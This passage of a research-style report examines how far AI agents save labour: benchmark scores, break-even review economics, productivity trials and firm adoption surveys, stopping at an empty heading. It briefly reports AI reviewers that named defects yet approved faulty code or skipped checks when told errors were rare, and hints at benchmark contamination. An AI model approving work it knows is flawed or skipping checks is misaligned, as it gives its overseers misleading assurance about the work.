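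In *GDPval*, experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and spend over an hour on each comparison. The blinding isn't perfect, because models have recognisable habits; Grok, for example, occasionally referred to itself by name. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the expert prefers the model's work or calls it a tie.

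In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

Some of this may reflect familiarity with the published tasks. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models, has extended GDPval with tasks that it keeps from model developers. Mercor's *OTS held out GDPval leaderboard*, which uses the company's own scoring, reports that Claude Opus 5 gets 85.6% on the published tasks but 62.9% on the new ones. Fable 5 falls much less, from 78.6% to 65.3%, and moves from last to first among the five models listed. Harder tasks alone should have lowered all the models' scores by about the same amount, so the uneven drops suggest that some models do better on the published tasks partly because those tasks, or similar ones, were in their training data.

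Agents score lower on two other tests of professional work. Mercor's APEX-Agents has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, which take people about two hours on average and require the agent to find what it needs among irrelevant files. Brand and Burnham reported a best score of 30% in February 2026, when the best GDPval score was 74%. Researchers at UC Berkeley developed Agents' Last Exam with over 300 expert advisers, and its long tasks require many tools. According to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*, Fable 5 came third with 22.0%, just behind a model that scored less than half as much as Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index.

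| Test | Work | Average human time | Who judges | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance projects, mostly visual or audio | 29 hours | Trained people | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| GDPval | Tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | Experts in the occupation | 84.9% (April 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law | 2 hours | An AI model with a checklist | 30% (February 2026) |

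### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.25% on the Remote Labor Index, so differences between models can't explain the gap. Grading probably explains little of it either, since both tests have people compare the AI's work with a professional's and count a tie as a success. Success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects get longer, which counts against the seemingly obvious explanation that its projects are longer.

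GDPval and the Remote Labor Index differ mainly in what the agent has to produce. Most GDPval tasks require a document, a spreadsheet or slides, which a language model can write largely as text or code and then reread. Most Remote Labor Index projects require something that a person looks at, listens to or plays. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check and correct such work. Checking helps on GDPval too. When OpenAI's researchers told GPT-5 to inspect its files as images and made other improvements to its set-up, experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

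The choice of projects widens the gap. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing and related categories because AI could already do many of those projects, whereas research and writing make up most of GDPval. If, for illustration, a fifth of the projects were writing and agents succeeded on 80% of those, Fable 5's rate would be about 29% instead of 15.8%. The 15.8% therefore doesn't estimate the share of all remote work, or even of all freelance work, that agents can do.

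Agents score low on the office work in APEX-Agents. Its cluttered folders may be part of the reason, since GDPval supplies only the files that each task needs. The APEX-Agents tasks were also revised to make them harder for models, so the scores may understate what agents can do with ordinary work in those professions.

### Clients, colleagues and continuing responsibility

Both tests begin after somebody has worked out what the client wants. The agent gets complete instructions, works alone and delivers once. OpenAI's researchers found that models did worse on GDPval when given less context, and in many jobs finding out the context is a large part of the work.

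The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that depend on talking to the client, working in a team or using the client's live systems, as well as work whose value takes months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. It therefore contains no customer service, project management or recruitment. GDPval leaves out tasks that involve communication between people, confidential personal data, specialised company software or a lot of unwritten knowledge. Because of these gaps, Brand and Burnham expect that even near-perfect scores would mean people delegating and checking more of their work, rather than agents replacing whole jobs.

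An agent might reconcile one month's accounts perfectly from a tidy folder. But an accountant also has to notice that an invoice never arrived, persuade the client to look for it, remember in March what the two of them agreed in October, and answer the tax authority's questions about it a year later.

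## When does an agent that sometimes fails save labour?

An agent that fails half the time can still save labour if checking its work is much quicker than doing the task. A bookkeeper who can check a reconciliation in ten minutes loses little time by letting an agent try it first.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a person can do a task at a cost of H. A firm gives the task to an agent instead, whose attempt costs a, and pays somebody v to review the result. The agent succeeds with probability p. If the reviewer catches every failure and a person then redoes the task from scratch, the expected cost is

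a + v + (1 − p)H

This is less than H whenever p is greater than (a + v)/H.

Suppose a task takes a person eight hours at $60 an hour, so H is $480. The agent costs $20, and an hour of review costs $60. The threshold is then 80/480, or 17%, so even an agent that fails on four tasks out of five is worth trying. If the agent succeeds half the time, expected human time falls from eight hours to five, because the person spends one hour on review and has a 50% chance of spending another eight redoing the task. At a 95% success rate, it falls to 1.4 hours.

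The threshold is low because the review is short. If review took four hours, the agent would have to succeed 54% of the time to be worth using.

In practice v includes interventions during the task and repeated rounds of review, as well as a final check. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, more than half of the successful agent tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 code review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

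### GDPval's estimate of savings with review

OpenAI's *GDPval* applies the same formula to its 220 published tasks. An expert takes 404 minutes on average to complete a task, and graders spent 109 minutes assessing a piece of work. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes to produce one. The time threshold is therefore (109 + 4.5)/404, or 28%.

| Model | How often experts preferred its work | Speed-up, model alone | Speed-up with review, one try | Speed-up with review, repeated tries |
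|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

GPT-4o is well below the threshold and would slow an expert down, while o4-mini is barely above it and would make almost no difference. GPT-5's 90-fold advantage shrinks to 1.12-fold, a saving of about 44 minutes. The figures for repeated tries assume that every attempt has the same chance of success. That is too optimistic if agents repeatedly fail on the same tasks, as they do on METR's, although an expert can improve the instructions between attempts.

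These speed-ups are calculated, and nobody timed experts working this way. The calculations also use a strict rule that an expert redoes everything graders didn't prefer to a professional's work. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost, they rated only about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, and most often judged it usable but weaker. If experts redid only that 29%, the same formula would give a speed-up of about 2.2. Using GPT-5.5's later score of 84.9%, which counts ties as successes, gives about 2.3 if nothing else changes.

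Improving the model alone could not raise the figure much above 3.6. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives this ceiling from GDPval's numbers, because an expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing a perfect model's work. At GPT-5.5's score, review would take nearly two-thirds of the remaining human time, so faster review could save more time than a perfect agent would. The 109 minutes are only a rough guide, since the graders were comparing pieces of work, which differs somewhat from approving one for a client.

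### When review stops

A firm can also accept the agent's work unchecked. Suppose that in the eight-hour example an undetected failure costs L = $10,000. The expected cost without review is a + (1 − p)L, so dropping review pays when

(1 − p)(L − H) < v

That requires a failure rate below 60/9,520, or 0.63%, which means a success rate above about 99.4%. People then spend no time on the task, apart from any needed to deal with the failures that get through.

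As the agent's success rate rises from 95% to 99.4%, expected human time falls by only 21 minutes, from 1.4 hours to 1.05. After a slight further improvement, the firm stops reviewing the agent's work, which removes the remaining 63 minutes. Its expected cost is about $83 with or without review. Steady gains in reliability can therefore have little effect on staffing for some time and then a large one.

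Economists have found similar jumps in more general models. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) treats production as a sequence of steps in which a person checks only the last output of a chain of AI steps. Each chain therefore needs the same amount of review, whatever its length. Better AI may change little until it is reliable enough for a longer chain, when the firm hands over several steps at once. The paper's data show that AI tends to do neighbouring steps, which fits the theory but doesn't show that the jumps happen. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) also finds that firms' decisions to automate are discrete even if quality improves smoothly.

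The threshold for dropping review depends heavily on what a mistake costs. It is 88% if L is $1,000 and 99.94% if L is $100,000. Software teams seem to decide what to review in roughly this way. Among projects that accept some changes without review, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that agents' changes were accepted without review at a rate of 69% for tests, 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. The rate for changes written by people was between 8% and 14% for every kind of change.

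The decline may be gentler, because a reviewer can check less instead of stopping altogether. Lijo models checking as a search with diminishing returns, where the best amount of checking falls smoothly to zero as the agent improves. The jump in the example comes from treating review as all or nothing, which is partly realistic because a reviewer has to open the files and understand the brief before checking anything. A firm also has many tasks with different stakes, so its total staffing would fall in small steps unless one new model took many tasks over the threshold at once.

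The firm also has to know that the agent is reliable enough. Lijo points out that to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below q, a firm needs about 3/q reviews in a row without a failure, all on the same kind of task. For a rate of 0.63%, that is about 475 reviews. A firm with ten such tasks a week would need most of a year, and a firm with one a month would need 40 years. Firms are therefore likely to stop reviewing common, repetitive work first, even if agents are just as reliable at rarer tasks.

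Agents are probably far from a 99.4% success rate on eight-hour tasks. On the success curves discussed earlier, reaching that rate would require a 50% time horizon of about 880 hours if the failure rate is constant, or 2,900 hours on METR's logistic curve. Recent models have a reported horizon of about 40 hours.

### Reviewers miss errors

Human reviewers catch far fewer errors than the simple rule assumes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review article, reports that in controlled trials scientific peer reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors planted in manuscripts, and that training helped little. In *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026), people had an hour to find planted errors in an AI-written research paper. Those who had only the paper and its code found an average of 0.25 errors each, compared with 3.5 for those who could also question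 an AI "audit agent" with access to the full research record. The difference is large, though each group had only four people.

If a reviewer catches a share c of failures, the expected cost of delegation becomes a + v + (1 − p)[cH + (1 − c)L]. The table applies this formula to the same example.

| Share of failures caught | Delegating with review pays above | Dropping review pays above |
|---|---|---|
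| All | 17% | 99.4% |
| 90% | 72% | 99.3% |
| 70% | 88% | 99.1% |
| A third | 94% | 98.1% |

If reviewers miss one failure in ten, the reliability an agent needs rises from 17% to 72%, because each missed failure costs $10,000. The 17% threshold therefore applies only to work that is easy to check or cheap to get wrong. Poor review also lowers the reliability at which a firm would do better to skip review, since the firm is paying for a check that catches few failures.

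The lower rows are too pessimistic for two reasons. First, they leave out the costly mistakes that people make when they do the task alone. If people made such mistakes 5% of the time, the 94% would fall to 87%. Second, the trials counted individual errors, but a reviewer needs to find only one to send the work back. A reviewer who has a one-in-three chance of spotting each error has a 70% chance of spotting at least one of three.

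People may also become worse at checking as they come to trust the agent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. They made the first ten ratings correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the ratings were wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%, and that of inexperienced ones from 80% to 20%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. The share of failures that reviewers catch may therefore fall as agents improve, which the formula doesn't account for.

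### Agents that review agents

An inexpensive AI reviewer that catches most failures would let a firm stop human review much sooner. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. For the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. If a nearly free AI reviewer caught 71% of failures in the eight-hour example, the firm could drop the human reviewer once the agent succeeded 97.8% of the time, instead of 99.4%. If it caught 93%, the agent would need to succeed only 91% of the time.

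These thresholds are optimistic. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which somebody would have to investigate, and an agent's own mistakes may be harder for a similar model to notice than planted ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Shared mistakes also reduce the benefit of adding more reviewers. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges under the standard formula, n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

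An AI reviewer can also find a defect and approve the work anyway. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Haiku model, at a high effort setting, accepted 28 faulty pieces of code, and its reviews had named the defect in 16 of them.

The error rate a reviewer is told to expect also matters. Lijo had one Claude model check financial briefs drafted by another, with a wrong figure planted in 30% of them. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when told the true rate, but when told the rate was 3%, it usually checked nothing, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. Telling it to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference. The reviewer missed errors only in lines it never looked up, so the problem was a lack of checking rather than an inability to recognise mistakes.

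### Who pays for a missed error

The rule uses average costs, so it doesn't account for the risk of many failures happening together. A firm that runs 1,000 of the example tasks a month at 99.4% reliability should expect about six failures a month, costing roughly $60,000. If failures instead come from shared mistakes, such as misreading a new tax rule for every client, the firm may have none for years and then a thousand in one month, costing $10 million. The average monthly cost can be the same in both cases, but many firms would pay for extra review to avoid the second.

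The person who decides how carefully to check an agent's work may not be the one who bears the loss if the agent fails. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who weighs the effort of checking against a private loss that can differ from the employer's. In one example, a missed error costs the firm $10,000 but costs the employee the equivalent of $1,000. The employee stops checking once the agent is 88% reliable, though the firm would want checking to continue well past that point. The paper also shows that a better agent can make some employees' work less valuable to the firm, because they rationally check less. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) applies a similar argument to firms, which gain from using unchecked agents when other people bear part of the risk. It proposes liability rules that would make firms bear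 that risk.

Liability can also keep people in the process however reliable agents become. If an accountant who has to sign a filing spends an hour reading it first, the filing takes at least an hour of human time. Some companies impose a similar limit on themselves. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* reports that Claude writes about 80% of the code merged at Anthropic, while human engineers keep final approval.

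Review has already become a constraint in software. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review. In the survey, 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on agents to review code that those agents had written. Teams don't yet appear to be abandoning review altogether. Among projects with changes written by agents, the share accepting all of them unreviewed fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*. Other agents may be doing some of the additional reviewing, so the fall doesn't show that people are spending more time on it.

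## How much faster do people work with AI?

The break-even rule predicts how much labour an imperfect agent should save. Researchers have also timed people working with AI, or counted what they produced. The results range from finishing a task in less than half the time to taking 19% longer. Most of the evidence is about software, where agents are heavily used and the work leaves detailed records.

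### The chatbot studies

The early studies tested chatbots and autocomplete tools, which help with one step at a time. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support workers while their company gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. The less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the best became only slightly faster and gave slightly worse service.

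In a 2023 experiment published in *Science*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a randomly chosen half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time and graders rated their writing 18% higher, with weaker writers gaining the most.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran a similar trial with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced clearly better work, and those who had started below average improved most. But consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer on a business problem that the researchers expected GPT-4 to get wrong.

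Studies of programmers found the same range. In the trial in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023), programmers had to build a web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as the user types, finished 56% faster. Cui and colleagues tested Copilot in three field experiments with 4,867 developers doing their ordinary jobs. Completed tasks rose by 26%, though with a standard error of about ten percentage points, according to *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026). *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) adds that the gain was concentrated among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

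An assistant can pass on to beginners much of what experienced colleagues already know, so it has less to offer the experienced.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) recruited 16 unusually experienced developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had high standards for accepting changes.

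Each developer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as bug fixes, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. Because developers defined the tasks before the toss, they couldn't make AI look productive by choosing easier work or splitting a job into smaller pieces. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens and reported how long each task took.

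The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Most chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a saving of 39%, and experts in machine learning 38%.

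The developers' forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would be long. Some said that the work took less effort with AI, which may be easy to mistake for working faster.

The recordings show where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five of them:

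- the developers were too optimistic about AI, and so probably used it where it didn't help;
- they already knew the code very well;
- the projects were large and complex;
- the AI was unreliable;
- it lacked unwritten knowledge about the projects.

A common objection to the result is that the developers were inexperienced with the tools. Developers who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as the others, and developers did not clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use, though METR considers the evidence on this point unclear.

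Sixteen people are a small sample, and the confidence interval comes close to zero. Becker and colleagues also warned against generalising from the result, because their findings are consistent with large gains on new projects or unfamiliar code. The result is best read as evidence about experts working on code they know well, using models far behind current ones.

### Why the follow-up trial underestimates the gain

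METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten developers from the first trial, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported the results the following February in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

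METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, although METR was paying them to work on their own projects. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for fear of having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it.

For example, suppose AI halves the time for half of a developer's tasks and doesn't affect the rest, and that all the tasks take equally long without AI. The true average saving is 25%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks that AI speeds up, only a third of the tasks left in the trial are ones that AI speeds up, and the measured saving falls to 17%. Losing the most enthusiastic developers also lowers the measured saving.

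Developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make unaided work look faster than it was. METR paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which probably made this selection bias worse.

METR concluded that AI probably sped up these developers by early 2026, and that its estimates are probably a lower bound. Because both intervals include zero, this conclusion relies on interviews and the likely direction of the biases. It is reasonable, but the size of the gain remains unclear. METR thinks the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias on average, but the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI.

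### What METR has measured since

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording.

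Gains in speed and gains in value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, but without AI, they might never have thought the chart worth making.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public output from two of them, and judged that both had overstated their gains.

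Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from output instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. In Kwa's simplest model, if a researcher used to spend a share β of working time on coding, and code output rises by a factor M while other work stays the same, total output rises by

M^β

If β is 0.5 and M is 8, researchers produce 2.8 times as much. Kwa's best guess is lower, about 2.5 times, because AI probably helps less with the most important code.

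Kwa's estimate rests on a weak assumption, that a line of code is still worth as much as it was. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code for a task when they could use AI. Correcting for verbosity near the middle of that range lowers the estimate to about 2, and it falls further if much of the new code is barely useful. Other METR staff disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

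Making researchers 2.5 times as productive wouldn't make AI research 2.5 times as fast, because research also depends on computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the company's overall progress. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

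METR returned to random assignment in November 2026 and gave everyone the same task. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone had an agent, so this is the gain from a better model. The gain over working without AI would presumably be larger.

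### Coding agents in everyday work

Microsoft's developers already had Copilot in their code editors when the company introduced two command-line agents, Claude Code and Copilot CLI, in early 2026. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) counted merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted into a project. They used the output of colleagues who never adopted the agents to predict what early adopters would have produced without them. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

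The developers chose whether to use the agents, so this was not an experiment, and some may have adopted them just as they started a busy project. Murphy-Hill and colleagues repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened three months earlier and found no significant effect. That makes it less likely that adopters' output was already growing faster than other developers', but it can't rule out another change that coincided with the real rollout. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two agents.

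Developers merged 50% more pull requests in weeks when they used agents on five or more days than in their own weeks without agents. This figure is harder to trust than the 24%, because someone who is on holiday or in meetings all week uses agents less and merges less code.

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) reports a less encouraging result from a natural experiment. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a US government directive cut off all customers' access to it for 19 days. Hua followed 297 developers who had started using it. Most switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of coding ability. Hua compared the 297 with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

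Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by 1.4 percentage points (interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also examined five ordinary model upgrades, in which developers chose when to switch, and found a change of −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to 0.2).

The merge rate is a poor test of whether a new model is better. These developers were already merging about 93% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the request also merged it 95% of the time, usually without anyone else's approval, so a merge mainly shows that the developer was satisfied with the work.

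Hua's count of merged pull requests per week is more informative because it has no ceiling. After developers upgraded, their count rose by 2.4% relative to that of developers who hadn't switched, with an interval from −4.9% to 10.2%, so a large immediate jump is unlikely. But the comparison covers only one week on either side of each upgrade, which gives people little time to learn what a new model can do.

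Hua suspects that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. This would also explain why METR's pilot found such a large gain from a better model. A script can nearly always run a little faster, so any improvement in ability could improve the result on METR's task, whereas a better model can't improve on a routine bug fix that already works. The pilot also compared models that were further apart.

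### Customer service with a supervised agent

In one trial outside software development, an agent dealt directly with customers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, in August 2024. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of them to supervise an agent that handled standard enquiries, while they still handled the rest themselves. The agent or its monitoring software could pass a chat to the worker, who could also step in at any time.

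Chats became shorter on average, and customers were about as likely as before to come back with the same problem. But customers gave substantially lower ratings to the kinds of chat that the agent handled. Workers were good at rescuing chats when the agent had met a technical problem it couldn't solve. They did worse when the software transferred a chat to them because the customer was already upset, and they made less effort in those chats, sending fewer messages and offering fewer solutions. They did better when they stepped in earlier on their own initiative.

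The agent was eligible to handle fewer than 10% of all chats, and the workers gave more attention to the rest. Across all chats, service became faster without a material change in quality. To find both the benefit to the other chats and the unhappy customers, the study had to look beyond the agent's own chats and measure more than speed.

### Why the results differ

The coding studies differ in what they compare as well as in what they count.

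| Study | Compared with | Measure | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | No AI | Time per task | 19% more |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | No AI | Time per task | 18% less |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026 | Older AI tools | Merged pull requests | 24% more |
| Hua, 2026 | Older Claude models | Merged pull requests per week | 2.4% more (not significant) |
| METR, November 2026 | Older Claude model | Working time to reach a set result | 45% less |

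Reviewers have trouble combining such results because studies measure productivity in different ways. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of developers' productivity, of which a typical study used five. They concluded that AI can help, but that the evidence doesn't support any simple figure that applies in every context. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found only 14 suitable studies of programmers' productivity. Nine measured time per task, and most of the rest counted commits, which are saved changes to code.

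AI can increase the number of commits developers make much more than the number of releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched data on more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use. Commits rose by 40% with autocomplete, 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents. But with autonomous agents, the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. That is 2.8 times the commits for 1.3 times the releases, or about twice as many commits per release. Some of the extra commits may have improved the releases, which a count of releases doesn't measure.

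Part of the shrinkage is arithmetic. If a share s of the work on a product becomes g times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1/(1 − s + s/g)

If coding takes half the time on a software project, doing it ten times as fast makes the project about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the speed. The other half includes deciding what to build, reviewing the code and getting approval to release it. An MIT Sloan article similarly concludes from the research that the gain depends on whether AI also eases the stages after coding.

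The gains also depend on experience, though the early pattern of large gains for beginners may not hold for agents. At Microsoft, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found larger gains among both junior developers and senior managers than among people in the middle. One developer in their survey thought agents suit senior people best, because senior people know how to divide up a job and check the results. A beginner who can't tell good code from bad gets less from an agent.

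Self-reported productivity gains are usually higher than measured ones, but not by a fixed amount that one could subtract. Anthropic's engineers reported a 50% gain in late 2025, according to O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck*. METR's 40-point gap between belief and measurement comes from 16 developers using older tools, so it can't be used to work out the true gain at Anthropic. But it shows that people can practice with AI for hours without learning how much time it saves them.

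### Agents that work alone for hours

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to leave an agent alone for hours and accept what it produced. In METR's trials, developers worked with AI on tasks of a few hours at most. Alibaba gave every agent a supervisor. The Microsoft study includes people who delegated whole tasks, but its average combines them with people who supervised every step. One senior developer there described typically giving an agent five to ten clarifications per assignment and doing other work during the 10 to 15 minutes each round took.

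Working in parallel like this makes time per task a misleading measure of productivity. Suppose a developer could do a task in an hour, while an agent takes two hours but needs only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. The task takes twice as long with the agent, but it takes two-thirds less labour if the developer spends the other 100 minutes on different work. METR found that developers running several agents had trouble reporting their time for this reason, and its November pilot counted only active human time.

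The gain is also limited by how much work people can delegate completely. Hua reports that more than half of the Anthropic engineers in the same survey said they could fully hand off no more than 20% of their work. If an agent did that 20% without taking any human time, and the rest took as long as before, output per person would rise by 25%. At 80%, it would rise fivefold. The experiments so far mostly measure people near the 20% end of that range, where an agent's help with the remaining work matters more than what it does alone.

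## Why do gains on tasks show up late in firms and national statistics?

Few executives have noticed gains like these in their own firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. More than 90% said AI had not affected their firm's employment over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee, the survey's measure of productivity. The often-quoted figure of eight in ten comes from the paper's February version, before a revision in March.

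The executives chose from five answers, ranging from a fall of more than 5% to a rise of more than 5%. Counting a small effect as 2.5% and a large one as 7.5%, the researchers estimated that AI had raised productivity by an average of 0.29% over the three years. The executives expected productivity to rise by 1.4% and employment to fall by 0.7% over the next three years. American executives expected productivity to rise by 2.25%.

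These executives have predicted their own firms' sales and employment well a year ahead, which is some reason to take their answers seriously. But separating AI's effect on sales per employee from other changes is much harder, so some who reported "no impact" may have missed one. Most of the three-year period also came before the agents of 2026.

Small effects are unsurprising because people were using AI so little. American employees who answered the same questions reported using it for an average of about 1.8 hours a week. If AI made them 25% more productive in those hours, it saved them 27 minutes, or about 1% of a 40-hour week. Even if it doubled their speed, it would save them only 4.5% of the week.

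### How many firms use AI?

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used it in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% said so (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The bureau then broadened the question to cover any business function. Under the new wording, the share rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026 (Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*).

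Other surveys give much higher figures.

| Survey | Date | Share of firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau, all businesses | October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US Census Bureau, 250 or more employees | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, United States | November 2025 | 78% |
| UK government | January to April 2026 | 32% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, Britain | November 2025 to January 2026 | 71% |

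The figure for large American firms is an average over six surveys and comes from *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026). The British government's figure had doubled from 16% a year earlier, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026).

Much of the gap between the two surveys probably comes from how they ask about AI use. Yotzov and colleagues gave executives a list of technologies, including text generation and robotics, and counted a firm as an AI user if it used any of them. The Census Bureau asks one general question about use in the last two weeks. A finance director whose marketing team sometimes generates images might tick a box on the list but still answer no to the Census Bureau's question.

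Trends within one survey are therefore safer to use than levels, though the Census trend may soon be harder to interpret. Since 19 October, because of an executive order, the bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called AI. The regular question also mentions virtual agents only as an example, so a firm that delegates whole projects is counted the same as one that uses a chatbot for emails.

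### What the national figures show

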